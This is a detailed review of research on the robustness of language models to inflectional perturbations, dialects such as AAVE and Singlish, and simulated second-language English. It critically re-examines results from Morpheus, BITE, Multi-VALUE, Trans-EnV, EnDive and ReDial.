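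Four passes brought SpanBERT's clean score on the full question set back to within 0.6 points of the original, but its score on answerable questions fell further. Since about half of the full set has no answer, the model must have improved on those questions. It may simply have become more likely to reply "no answer", which would not help users whose questions have answers.

Tan and colleagues set the sampling weights using the same development and test sets that supplied the final scores, which is a flaw. The leak is probably minor for question answering, because only the counts of inflection types passed into training, and drawing inflections with equal probability gave similar results. After one pass, equal weights gave a clean F1 of 84.52 on answerable questions and 87.12 on all questions, compared with 86.80 and 86.00 for the weighted version. Tan and colleagues report no such check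 for translation.

The translation results also offer evidence about why clean scores fall. When Tan and colleagues trained on altered copies of only a twentieth of the data, clean BLEU fell to 30.90. With a quarter of the data it was 36.59, and with all of it 40.60. The loss shrinks as data grows, which is consistent with the explanation of Raghunathan and colleagues. But Tan and colleagues did not train a comparison model further on the same fractions of unaltered text, so the model may have lost accuracy because it overfitted a small sample.

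### Separating words from their endings

Adversarial fine-tuning has to be repeated for every task, so *Mind Your Inflections!* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) changes the input instead. Its method, Base-Inflection Encoding (BITE), replaces each inflected noun, verb or adjective with its base form followed by a marker for the type of inflection. The table applies BITE to the earlier question, assuming that the program labels every part of speech correctly.

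| Original word | Encoding | Word after the attack | Encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | be + third-person present | are | be + other present |
| suspended | suspend + participle | suspended | suspend + participle |
| team | team | team | team |
| scheduled | schedule + participle | schedule | schedule |
| return | return | returned | return + past |

The base forms are the same in both versions, and only the markers differ. Without BITE, the model may receive "scheduled" and "schedule" as separate units and have to learn that they are related. The problem is worse for pairs such as "took" and "take", which share few letters. After BITE, an ordinary tokenizer splits any rare base forms into smaller pieces.

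BITE makes encodings more stable, in Jones and colleagues' sense, because part of each word's encoding stays the same when its inflection changes. Unlike their typo encodings, BITE loses almost no information, since a program can usually reconstruct the original sentence from the base forms and markers.

Tan and colleagues tested BERT on MNLI, an inference task like SNLI. It has one test set from genres in the training data and another from new genres. They also compared BITE with adversarial fine-tuning, which gives BERT an extra pass on inflected copies of the data. To make the comparison fairer, they gave a BITE model an extra pass on unaltered data.

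| Model | Familiar genres, clean | Familiar genres, under attack | New genres, clean | New genres, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.44% | 58.70% | 83.59% | 59.75% |
| BERT with BITE | 83.01% | 76.11% | 83.50% | 76.64% |
| BERT, adversarial fine-tuning | 83.86% | 83.87% | 83.86% | 75.77% |
| BERT with BITE, extra pass | 82.21% | 81.05% | 83.36% | 81.04% |

BITE raised accuracy under attack by 17 points on both sets and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.4 points, a drop that may be due to chance on sets of 10,000 examples. With an extra pass, it did equally well under attack on familiar and new genres. Adversarial fine-tuning lost 8 points when the genre changed, a drawback for developers who can't predict what users will write about. Its result on familiar genres looks too good, because the score under attack is slightly above the clean score, and an attack that keeps only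 changes that raise the loss should hardly ever help the model.

Adversarial fine-tuning raised BERT's clean scores, although it had lowered SpanBERT's. On answerable SQuAD questions, BERT's F1 rose from 74.58 to 79.07. Tan and colleagues think the extra training explains the gain, since the inflected copies add several times as many updates as a pass through the original data. They didn't give ordinary BERT the same number of extra updates on unaltered text, so the benefit of longer training could be hiding any harm from the inflections.

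BITE also improved a translation model trained from scratch on English and German. Clean BLEU rose from 29.13 to 29.61, and BLEU under attack rose from 14.71 to 17.77. The model with BITE still lost 40% of its clean score under attack, so keeping the base forms constant protected it only partly.

### The value of the endings

Tan and colleagues also trained a version of BITE that replaces every marker with the same dummy symbol. "Plays" and "played" then both become "play" plus the dummy, so the input no longer shows which inflection was used. A German translation has to distinguish the two, since "she plays" is "sie spielt" and "she played" is "sie spielte".

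| Task | Clean, true markers | Clean, dummy | Under attack, true markers | Under attack, dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (BLEU) | 29.61 | 28.14 | 17.77 | 20.91 |
| MNLI, familiar genres | 83.01% | 82.28% | 76.11% | 80.17% |
| MNLI, new genres | 83.50% | 83.18% | 76.64% | 81.21% |
| SQuAD 2.0, all questions (F1) | 72.71 | 72.90 | 69.23 | 69.29 |

For translation, hiding the type of inflection raised the score under attack by 3.1 BLEU and lowered the clean score by 1.5. This is direct evidence of a trade-off, because the two versions differ only in the information the model receives. The clean loss can't come from loose bounds or mislabelled training examples, since the training used no altered text. Endings carry information needed for translation, so hiding them makes the model less accurate on clean text as well as harder to attack.

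The effect on accuracy depends on the task. On MNLI, clean accuracy fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points, which could be due to chance, while accuracy under attack rose by 4 to 5 points. MNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, which seldom depends on tense or on whether a noun is plural. On SQuAD as a whole, the dummy made almost no difference. The separate figures for answerable questions probably contain an error, because the dummy version scores higher under attack (70.68) than on clean questions (68.85).

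The experiment may understate the value of inflections. Uninflected words get no symbol, so the dummy symbol still distinguishes "play" from "played" and "team" from "teams". It also removes only some of the differences between varieties. AAVE speakers may write "They seen it" for "They saw it", and the dummy makes these two sentences identical. But the Singlish "He want to see" still differs from "He wants to see", because only "wants" gets a dummy, and a model could learn to rely on that difference.

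Morpheus can also attack the surviving difference, which may be one reason the dummy version still loses 2 points on MNLI. Tan and colleagues blame the part-of-speech program, which mislabeled "turns" in "it could turns out even better" as a noun in its base form and left the -s in place. The program was 97.2% accurate on *Wall Street Journal* articles, but it is likely to make more mistakes on the dialect text BITE is meant for. Tan and colleagues suggest training it on dialect data.

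### The test on dialect text

For lack of question-answering or inference tests in AAVE or Singlish, Tan and colleagues measured how well BERT predicts words in text from speakers. The measure, pseudo-perplexity, hides words and asks the model to guess them from the rest of the sentence:

pseudo-perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σᵢ ln p(wᵢ | the other words)),

where N is the number of hidden words and p is the probability the model gives to the right one. If the model gives every hidden word a probability of one tenth, its pseudo-perplexity is 10. Lower is better.

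Tan and colleagues trained BERT further on Wikipedia and a collection of books, once with BITE and once without, and used no dialect text. They also tried reducing words to their base forms without adding markers. The AAVE test consists of transcribed interviews with African Americans born between 1891 and 2005, about 1.1 million words. The Singapore test is 46 million words from a computer-help forum.

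| Text | Ordinary BERT | Base forms only | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore forum | 92.58 | 85.43 | 52.67 |
| AAVE interviews | 13.92 | 13.27 | 9.84 |
| Standard English | 7.72 | 7.87 | 7.92 |

Tan and colleagues report that with BITE, BERT's pseudo-perplexity on the two dialect collections fell to 50–65% of the ordinary model's, though the final figures in their appendix come to 57% for the forum and 71% for the interviews. BITE was slightly worse on Standard English. They conclude that it helps BERT generalise to dialects it hasn't seen.

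Most of the improvement in pseudo-perplexity comes from counting more units. BITE splits each inflected word in two, which turns the 1.14 million words of the interviews into 1.32 million units. The total penalty for wrong guesses, the sum in the formula, hardly changed (452,269 without BITE and 453,031 with it), so dividing it by more units gives a lower average. If both totals were divided by the original number of words, the pseudo-perplexities would be 13.9 without BITE and 14.0 with it. For the forum, the two would be within 3% of each other. On Standard English, the same calculation raises BITE's figure to 10.8.

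Tan and colleagues chose their denominator because dividing by the original number of words would penalise BITE for producing longer sequences. The objection is reasonable, since the model has more to predict, but the extra units are also easier to predict. For example, a verb and the past-tense marker that follows it are each a good clue to the other. The version with dummy symbols had the lowest pseudo-perplexity on all three collections, which Tan and colleagues attribute to how predictable the dummies are.

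Using base forms alone avoids the problem, because the number of words stays the same. Pseudo-perplexity then falls by 8% on the forum and 5% on the interviews, and rises by 2% on Standard English. Even these figures may overstate the benefit, because guessing "walk" is easier than guessing which form of "walk" the speaker used. Any real gain on dialect text is probably small.

Pseudo-perplexity measures how predictable a text's words are to the model, not how accurately the model performs a task. A model may still answer a question with predictable wording incorrectly. The three collections also differ in topic and in whether people spoke or wrote, so the gaps between them don't isolate the effect of variety. Neither of the two papers tested an adversarially fine-tuned model on text by speakers of any variety, so they provide no direct evidence that robustness to Morpheus helps these speakers.

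### Weak points and real errors

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Morpheus finds the forms on which a particular model fails, not the errors that second-language speakers make, and that some of its sentences are unrealistic. Salesforce's blog post describes them as worst-case scenarios. It also suggests replacing the sampling weights with the frequencies of a dialect, so that developers could train a model for one community. However, the sampler ignores context. Even if it matched how often AAVE speakers use a verb without -s, it would add or remove the -s regardless of the subject, producing "they wants" as well as "he want".

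*A Study of Morphological Robustness of Neural Machine Translation* (Jayanthi and Pratapa, 2021) compared this kind of attack with the writing of real learners of German and Russian. The models translated from those languages into English. The attack made up to 50 randomly inflected versions of each sentence and kept the one with the worst translation. BLEU fell from 38.33 to 18.50 for Russian and from 48.40 to 33.43 for German.

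Jayanthi and Pratapa then took learners' texts that teachers or other annotators had corrected, and restored only the inflection errors. The texts had no reference translations, so they compared the translation of each text with that of its fully corrected version. A score of 100 would mean that the errors made no difference. The scores were 85.77 for Russian and 89.60 for German. They read some of the translations and found that most of the changes were justified. They call the models "quite robust" to learners' errors, although the same models had lost a third to a half of their BLEU under attack.

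The contrast suggests that the attack greatly exaggerates what learners experience, although the two kinds of score aren't directly comparable and learners' sentences may contain fewer errors than attacked ones. In another Russian test set, the attack changed a median of five words per sentence. Some of its changes also altered the meaning. Russian marks subject and object by word endings, so new endings turned "The coach fully supported the player" into a sentence in which the player supported the coach. The model lost points for translating the new sentence correctly.

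Other attacks are based on real errors. *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (2020) describes attacks that insert the kinds of mistake found in a corpus of essays by learners in Singapore. These attacks still search for the most damaging version, but their mistakes go beyond inflections. Morpheus is still used to imitate learners, however. *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)* (2026) extends it to speech translation and cites the 2020 ratings as confirmation that it simulates non-native writing, although those ratings established less than that.

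Training on more realistic errors may also reduce clean accuracy less. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, put one error into each sentence where possible: a wrong article, a wrong preposition, or a noun switched between singular and plural. For English, they chose the replacement articles and prepositions using statistics from learners' writing. They fine-tuned four translation models on these sentences and, as a control, on the same sentences without errors. Tan and colleagues had no such control for SpanBERT or Transformer-big.

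When M2M100 translated from English to Spanish, the control scored 77.28 on clean text and 76.22 on text with wrong noun numbers, while the model trained on the errors scored 77.58 and 77.50. These scores come from COMET, an automatic measure that agrees with human judgements better than BLEU does. Across all four models and three error types, training on errors changed clean scores by between −0.07 and +0.37 points relative to the control, so it did almost no harm to the translation of clean text. However, the test errors were of the same type as the training errors, and Issam and colleagues caution that synthetic errors may not closely resemble natural ones.

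They also studied how the models become robust and found that early layers detect that a word is wrong, and later layers move its vector towards that of the correct form. Training on errors strengthens this second step. This correction helps a learner who meant to write the standard form. But if an AAVE speaker writes "Sue be singing", a model that corrected *be* to *is* would lose the habitual meaning.

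The problem persists in larger models. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) reports that large language models' performance drops more when second-language English and typos occur together than when either occurs alone. The combined loss was often smaller than the sum of the separate losses on tasks with fixed answers, and sometimes larger on open-ended tasks. A test that changes only inflections can therefore miss part of the difficulty second-language writers face.

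## Benchmarks rewritten into other varieties of English

In 2020 Tan and colleagues had no question-answering test in AAVE or Singlish. Researchers have since made such tests by rewriting Standard English ones automatically. The answer key stays the same, so if the rewriting preserves the meaning, any difference in score comes from the wording. Models from 2024 and 2025 usually lose one to five points on the dialect versions. Reported losses on simulated L2 English are much larger, but some of them probably come from faults in the rewriting.

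### Grammar rules from an atlas

The benchmark *VALUE* (2022) used 11 rules to turn GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, into AAVE. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-VALUE*, extended the approach to 189 rules and 50 varieties. Each rule implements one feature from eWAVE and relies on a parser, a program that labels the grammatical role of every word. The *give* passive of Singlish is one such feature. For the invented sentence "The dog was chased by the cat", the rule works as follows:

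1. Find a passive verb that has both a subject ("the dog") and an agent ("the cat").
2. Write the subject, then *give*, then the agent.
3. Add the verb in its base form.

The result, "The dog give the cat chase", still means that the cat did the chasing. Swapping synonyms or inflections could never produce it.

The program applies a feature wherever it fits if eWAVE lists it as pervasive or obligatory, 60% of the time if it has the middle rating, and 30% of the time if it is rated extremely rare. These rates are rough. Speakers in the Los Angeles study left out *are* far more often than *is*, and 30% is high for a form that an expert calls extremely rare.

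Ziems and colleagues had 72 speakers of ten varieties mark errors in about 19,000 pairs of sentences. Of the 92 rules with enough judgements, 74 were more than 95% accurate and none fell below 81%. But several rules can apply to one sentence, so errors accumulate. Speakers found errors in 17% of the rewritten questions in Chicano English and 34% of those in Indian English. The panel also had only one speaker of Urban African American English and none of Singlish.

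Speakers of Chicano and Indian English then corrected the faulty questions, which came from CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage. The model RoBERTa had an F1 of 81.8 on the Standard English questions, 76.1 on the automatic Indian English version and 77.7 on the corrected one. The corrections removed more than a quarter of the measured drop in F1. In Chicano English they made almost no difference (81.5 and 81.6).

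The original results show how models of that period coped:

| Test and model | Standard | Chicano | Appalachian | Urban African American | Indian | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (F1), RoBERTa | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.1 | 76.6 | 76.1 | 68.8 |
| Database queries (accuracy), T5-3b | 75.6 | 73.4 | 69.3 | 66.9 | 66.5 | 64.9 |
| Translation into German (BLEU), NLLB 1.3B | 42.6 | 40.6 | 37.5 | 34.2 | 29.4 | 25.3 |

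For CoQA, Ziems and colleagues divide each loss by the dialect score, so their 18.9% for RoBERTa on Singapore English is a relative decrease of 15.9% by the definition used here. In CoQA, a question in Indian English refers to a passage in Standard English, and the mismatch could cause errors. Results on Spider rule out this explanation of the losses, because Spider's questions are about databases, which have no dialect, and T5-3b still lost about as many points.

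### The costliest grammatical features

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, ran Multi-VALUE on three other tests. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions that people typed into Google, SciQ of science exam questions, and MMLU of exam questions in 57 subjects. The researchers rewrote the questions and left passages and answer options alone. GPT-4o-mini had these accuracies over all the questions:

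| Test | Standard | Chicano | Appalachian | Southern US | African American | Indian | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 87.7% | 87.3% | 86.4% | 85.9% | 85.9% | 85.4% | 84.6% |
| SciQ | 97.7% | 97.6% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 97.0% | 96.5% | 96.1% |
| MMLU | 71.5% | 70.8% | 70.5% | 70.2% | 69.7% | 68.9% | 68.7% |

The largest loss for any of their three models was 5.6 points, for Mistral 7B on BoolQ in Singapore English. Their abstract instead reports a reduction of up to 20%, which counts only questions that a model first answered correctly in Standard English and so ignores wrong answers that became right after the rewriting. Gemma 2B, the smallest model, scored 34.1% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. In Singapore English it missed 21.6% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, but its overall score was still 34.1% because it gained as many correct answers as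 it lost. Much of the reduction therefore came from a weak model changing its guesses.

Pan and colleagues also applied the rules one at a time. The last column of the table is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the two columns before it.

| Feature | Varieties | Questions it can alter | Accuracy lost on them | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "it is" for "there is" | African American, Appalachian, Singapore | 1,629 | 3.1 points | about 50 |
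| "can or not?" at the end of a question | Singapore | 3,759 | 3.0 points | about 110 |
| Phrase moved to the front | Indian | 14,760 | 1.8 points | about 260 |
| "y'all" for "you" | African American, Appalachian, Southern US | 1,377 | 1.3 points | about 20 |
| Omitted prepositions | Singapore | 28,036 | 1.2 points | about 340 |
| Omitted *be* before a noun | African American, Singapore | 5,911 | 1.0 point | about 60 |

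They say that "it is", "y'all" and omitted *be* explain most of the loss in several dialects. This is true only of questions that contain the feature and that the model had answered correctly in Standard English, where a single feature accounts for 64–85% of the loss in the American dialects. But few questions can contain "it is" or "y'all" in this sense. Omitted prepositions do less damage each time but occur almost everywhere, so they cause far more wrong answers in total. Ziems and colleagues had also suspected that these omissions caused many of the errors in Singapore English.

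Together, features can lower a model's score by more than the sum of their separate effects. On 4,452 questions that could contain three of the Singapore features, each feature alone lowered the score by 0.3 to 0.5 points, for a total of 1.2, but all three together lowered it by 2.0 points. A test that uses too many features per sentence may therefore exaggerate the loss by more than the extra features' separate effects would suggest.

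### Language models as rewriters

Writing 189 rules by hand takes a lot of work, and a parser can misread a sentence. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Trans-EnV*, gave the rewriting to language models and added L2 English. They produced 38 varieties of six tests: 18 dialects and 20 kinds of L2 English, one for each combination of ten first languages and two levels of proficiency. The dialects include AAVE, Irish and Newfoundland English but not Indian or Singapore English. The method has five steps:

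1. **Collect features.** For a dialect, these are the features that eWAVE rates as pervasive or obligatory. For L2 English they come from two sources. The English Grammar Profile lists 1,222 constructions with the level at which learners master them, and the method removes those above the target level. For each first language, Lee and colleagues ran a grammar checker over learners' texts and kept the errors that were significantly associated with that language at the same level, about ten per language.
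2. **Write a guideline for each feature.** GPT-4 wrote questions that decide whether the feature can apply, followed by instructions for applying it. The guideline for missing articles asks whether a noun needs an article and, if so, says to delete it.
3. **Simplify the vocabulary**, for L2 English only. At most 15% of the words may be above the target level, and the method discards items that it can't simplify enough.
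4. **Rewrite.** The model Gemma-2-27B goes through the features in random order and applies each one that fits.
5. **Check the meaning.** After each change, Llama-3.3-70B compares the result with the original, and the method drops the change if the meaning differs.

In one of their examples, "There are 66 fish" became "There are 66 fishs" and then "There's 66 fishs".

Three annotators approved 23 of 25 changes by Gemma, but in a larger test of the checker, about one in six of the changes it accepted had altered the meaning. The checker is also instructed to ignore missing or incorrect prepositions. In another published example, a statement that Joe has twice as many cars as Robert became "Joe has twice many car Robert". A reader can still work that out, but a preposition can change the answer to an arithmetic problem, as in "the price fell by $5" and "the price fell to $5".

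The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary model, and o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers. ARC contains science questions, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text, and in WinoGrande, it chooses which of two words fills a gap.

| Test | Model | Standard | 18 dialects | L2, basic | L2, intermediate |
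|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | GPT-4o-mini | 92.2% | 91.2% | 78.3% | 79.7% |
| ARC | o4-mini | 97.0% | 96.3% | 86.3% | 85.9% |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4o-mini | 69.4% | 68.9% | 62.8% | 63.7% |
| TruthfulQA | o4-mini | 76.1% | 73.4% | 66.7% | 68.2% |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini | 93.0% | 90.5% | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| GSM8K | o4-mini | 96.4% | 94.2% | 76.5% | 79.8% |
| HellaSwag | GPT-4o-mini | 86.0% | 84.0% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
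| HellaSwag | o4-mini | 79.4% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 79.0% |
| WinoGrande | GPT-4o-mini | 70.5% | 60.6% | 38.5% | 37.6% |
| WinoGrande | o4-mini | 85.6% | 74.9% | 43.6% | 42.9% |

Lee and colleagues report maximum drops of 12.5% for dialects and 46.3% for L2 English. Both seem to be losses in points on WinoGrande, averaged over varieties. DeepSeek-R1-70B fell from 86.4% to 74.0% on the dialects, and Qwen-2.5-72B from 83.7% to 37.4% on intermediate L2 English. A single dialect could produce a larger drop than the dialect average, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 91.1% to 68.3% on Newfoundland English. On the other five tests, the seven models typically lost one to three points on dialects. Each lost between 0.3 and 1.1 points on the AAVE version of GSM8K.

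The finding that variation harms reasoning more than knowledge also depends mostly on WinoGrande. On dialects, the average loss was 4.7 points for the three reasoning tests (GSM8K, HellaSwag and WinoGrande) and 1.3 for the three knowledge tests. Without WinoGrande, the reasoning loss is also 1.3. For L2 English, excluding WinoGrande reduces the reasoning loss from 22.6 points to about 13, compared with 10.9 for knowledge.

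The evidence on whether reasoning models are more robust is mixed. On GSM8K in basic L2 English, DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Llama model with extra training in reasoning, lost 15.6 points, while Llama-3.3-70B lost 19.4. But DeepSeek started 5 points lower, and its final score of 75.5% was slightly below Llama's 76.7%. DeepSeek was also more robust on MMLU, where its average on dialects was half a point above its Standard English score, while Llama's was 2 points below. In the table, the reasoning model o4-mini lost more than GPT-4o-mini on the dialect versions of TruthfulQA and WinoGrande, though it was more accurate on L2 English in every test.

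Its result on HellaSwag looks like a fault in the baseline. The version for the southeast of England changed only 23% of the items, which seems too few to explain why o4-mini scored 7 points higher on it than on the original.

### Why scores on simulated L2 English fell so far

The Standard English scores cover each whole test, but the L2 scores exclude items whose vocabulary the method couldn't simplify. At the basic level, only 52% of MMLU and 75% of WinoGrande remained, so the gaps there reflect both the new wording and the selection of items. If the discarded items were harder, the real loss is larger than the reported one.

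This problem almost disappears at the intermediate level, where 98.4% of WinoGrande items and 99.7% of GSM8K items remained. Discarding the rest could change a model's Standard English score by at most about a point and a half, so Qwen's losses of 46 points on WinoGrande and 16 on GSM8K must have another cause.

Damaged items are the most likely cause of the fall in accuracy on WinoGrande. Guessing between two options gives 50%, but all seven models averaged less than that at both levels. The prompt allowed them to reply "none of the above", which never counts as correct. The number of grammatical changes doesn't explain the fall, since Qwen scored 62.8% in Newfoundland English, with 7.6 changes per item, but 42.6% in the intermediate English of French speakers, with only 1.1.

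Unlike the dialect versions, the L2 versions have simplified vocabulary, which could easily break a WinoGrande item. Suppose the text is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too big" and the options are "trophy" and "suitcase". If the rewriting changes these words to "prize" and "bag" in the sentence but not in the options, neither option fits. Scores on items with only the vocabulary simplified would show whether this happened.

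The GSM8K results suggest a different loss of information. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's intermediate-level scores; the model scored 96.1% in Standard English. "Omits subjects" means that Lee and colleagues list this error for that first language.

| First language | Omits subjects | Changes per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | no | 1.1 | 91.5% |
| Italian | no | 1.1 | 91.1% |
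| German | no | 2.0 | 83.7% |
| Japanese | no | 3.1 | 82.7% |
| Chinese | yes | 2.2 | 76.7% |
| Russian | yes | 3.6 | 76.7% |
| Arabic | yes | 3.2 | 72.5% |
| Portuguese | yes | 3.3 | 72.4% |
| Spanish | yes | 3.6 | 72.3% |
| Turkish | yes | 3.3 | 72.1% |

The six languages with omitted subjects have the six lowest scores. Chinese scores lower than Japanese despite fewer changes per problem, so the number of changes doesn't fully explain the scores. In an arithmetic problem, the subject often identifies who owns what. "Tom has 5 apples and Ann has 3" could become "Has 5 apples and has 3", and a later question about Ann would have no answer. Learners who omit subjects usually do so when the context makes the subject clear, but a rewriting model may delete one that the reader needs. The checker should catch such cases, but it misses some. The strongest models also did no better than the others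 here. On the Arabic version, all seven models scored between 68% and 73%, as one would expect if roughly a quarter of the problems no longer contained enough information.

Lee and colleagues attribute the ranking partly to training data, since French and Italian text is more common than Arabic or Turkish text in two large collections. Spanish doesn't fit this explanation, because it is one of the most common languages on the web, yet its version scored no better than the Turkish one. The loss of about 5 points on the French and Italian versions is probably a better guide to what an intermediate learner would experience on such problems than the average loss of 16.5 points.

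### The effect of the rewriting method

In *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to rewrite items from 12 tests in AAVE and in Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and Singapore English. They gave it three example sentences from eWAVE for each variety instead of rules or guidelines. Native speakers rated a sample of 120 rewrites for meaning, fluency and style, and the average scores were between 6.0 and 6.6 out of 7.

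To make the benchmark more challenging, Gupta and colleagues then removed rewrites that were very similar to the original. For Indian English, this removed more than half of the items in eight of the 12 tests. The remaining items show how models handle heavy rewriting, but accuracy would probably fall less for a writer of Indian English whose questions are close to Standard English.

The table gives some of the results for DeepSeek-v3 in AAVE, with a direct prompt and with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. FOLIO tests logic, WSC tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to, and MBPP consists of short programming tasks.

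| Test | Standard, direct | AAVE, direct | Standard, step by step | AAVE, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 91.5% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 90.1% |
| FOLIO | 73.6% | 62.3% | 74.2% | 63.6% |
| GSM8K | 89.5% | 60.9% | 90.3% | 84.1% |
| WSC | 81.7% | 54.8% | 88.4% | 51.6% |
| MBPP | 85.9% | 85.3% | 74.3% | 86.5% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that models consistently do worse on dialects, but with step-by-step prompting, DeepSeek-v3 scored 12 points higher on MBPP in AAVE than in Standard English. It did similarly well in the other four varieties, so the cause is more likely a problem with the Standard English run than a benefit from dialect. The fall on WSC to nearly 50% resembles the one on WinoGrande. Both tests depend on one or two words in a short text, and a rewrite that changes those words can make an item unanswerable.

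DeepSeek-v3 lost between 6 and 29 points on EnDive's AAVE version of GSM8K, while no model lost more than 1.1 points on Trans-EnV's. The two benchmarks tested different models, and they also changed the problems to different degrees. Trans-EnV altered only 55% of the problems for AAVE, with an average of 0.8 dialect features per problem, while EnDive kept only heavily altered ones. The loss measured on either benchmark therefore depends on how much dialect the rewriting put into each item.

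### What simulated varieties can measure

Rewriting a benchmark keeps the topic, difficulty and correct answer the same, which Tan and colleagues could not do when they compared interviews with a computer-help forum. It can also isolate one feature, as Pan and colleagues did, and cover dozens of varieties with little effort. To test directly whether robustness carries over, a researcher could run SpanBERT on Multi-VALUE's questions before and after fine-tuning it on inflections, and see whether the gap between varieties shrinks and why. None of these four studies tested a model trained to withstand typos, synonyms or inflections, although Ziems and colleagues did train models on Multi-VALUE's output.

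The direction of a measured accuracy gap is more reliable than its size, because nobody has measured how often speakers use most of the dialect features in writing. Trans-EnV applies every listed feature that fits, and Multi-VALUE applies features at three fixed rates. The scores are not robust accuracies, because neither method searches for the wording that a model handles worst, and they are not averages over real usage, because neither samples how a community usually writes.

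Ziems and colleagues argue that a model will do at least as well for real speakers as it does on their automatic versions. Their evidence is the Indian English comparison, in which speakers edited questions that a program had rewritten. But Pan and colleagues cite a later study, described under "Tests on text written by speakers themselves", in which AAVE written by people lowered scores more than Multi-VALUE's version did.

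One reason may be that Multi-VALUE changes only grammar, so it leaves out the vocabulary that distinguishes varieties, as well as informal spelling and words from other languages.

These studies also provide little evidence about the newest systems, because the most recent models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, date from 2025. More recent work on dialects doesn't always use more recent models. In *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) had people rewrite 400 items into six groups of Vietnamese dialects and found an average loss of 2.8 points across ten models. The most accurate of these was GPT-4o, from 2024.

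Finally, a rewritten test still covers the same topics as the original. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, a statistics exam question begins "Y'all gotta construct a 94% confidence interval". Someone who says "y'all" to friends might well type that question in Standard English but use dialect to ask about a landlord or a sick child. None of these tests contains questions of that second kind.

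## Tests on text written by speakers themselves

Because rules like those of Multi-VALUE change only grammar, researchers have also tested models on text written by speakers of the varieties. Some ask speakers to rewrite existing test items or to write prompts for a given answer, and others collect text that people had already posted online. Text is more natural when the writers have more freedom, but it is then harder to tell whether the variety caused a difference in scores. The models in the English studies below date from 2024 or earlier.

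### Reasoning problems rewritten in AAVE

*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReDial, a parallel test set of 1,216 problems in Standard English and AAVE. The problems come from seven existing tests: HumanEval and MBPP for programming, GSM8K and SVAMP for arithmetic, LogicBench and FOLIO for logic, and AsyncHow for planning. The task in AsyncHow is to find the shortest time needed to finish a set of steps when some can be done at the same time.

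The researchers hired 13 people who described themselves as proficient speakers of AAVE, and gave the programming problems to those with a background in computer science. The writers had to keep numbers, units, names and code unchanged, but could rewrite the rest and add fillers to make it sound natural. Another speaker then checked each version for naturalness, and people who don't speak AAVE checked that it kept the essential information. GPT-4o then compared each version with the original three times. The researchers reread any version that it rejected all three times, and sent faulty ones back to the speakers.

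At least one doubtful problem remained in the test. In it, a man sold 4 fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday, and on Sunday he sold "15 more boxes of apple pie". GPT-4o took this to mean 15 more than on Saturday, which contradicts the first statement. Lin and colleagues count this as a failure of reasoning, but GPT-4o's interpretation is a natural one given the wording.

The table covers eight of the 13 models tested and shows the share of problems each solved with a direct prompt and with an added instruction to reason step by step. The model o1-preview, which reasons at length anyway, received only the direct prompt.

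| Model | Standard, direct | AAVE, direct | Standard, step by step | AAVE, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.2% | 86.6% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 86.8% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4 | 67.8% | 61.2% | 70.6% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | 75.9% | 71.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | 53.0% | 42.1% | 54.9% | 42.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.9% | 48.0% | 48.8% | 47.2% |
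| Mixtral-8x7B | 38.8% | 27.4% | 43.1% | 34.5% |

With direct prompts, the 13 models lost 6.8 points on average, and the loss was statistically significant for all of them except Llama-3-8B. They lost 6.9 points on programming, 6.2 on arithmetic, 5.8 on logic and 9.0 on planning. (The paper's summary tables swap the labels for arithmetic and logic, as its appendix shows.)

About four fifths of GPT-4o's 11.6-point loss comes from the planning problems, where its score fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. On everything else it lost only 2.9 points. When told to reason step by step, it solved 66.2% of the AAVE planning problems. Perhaps the AAVE wording had led it to answer at once instead of working through the steps, but Lin and colleagues didn't test this.

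Some other losses also seem to come from misread instructions. The speakers rewrote the whole prompt, including the directions on how to present the answer. In one programming problem, GPT-4o read "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general statement rather than an instruction to give the function that name. A correct program with the wrong name fails the automatic tests, though a user could still run it.

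Asking for step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap between Standard English and AAVE in five of the 12 models tested with and without it, and widened the gap in the other seven, most of all in GPT-4. Lin and colleagues also told models to rephrase each problem in Standard English before solving it. This generally raised scores on both versions, but scores on AAVE with rephrasing stayed below scores on Standard English without it. Rephrasing also tended to make answers longer, so an AAVE user who pays by length would pay more than a Standard English user who doesn't need rephrasing, and would still get less accurate answers.

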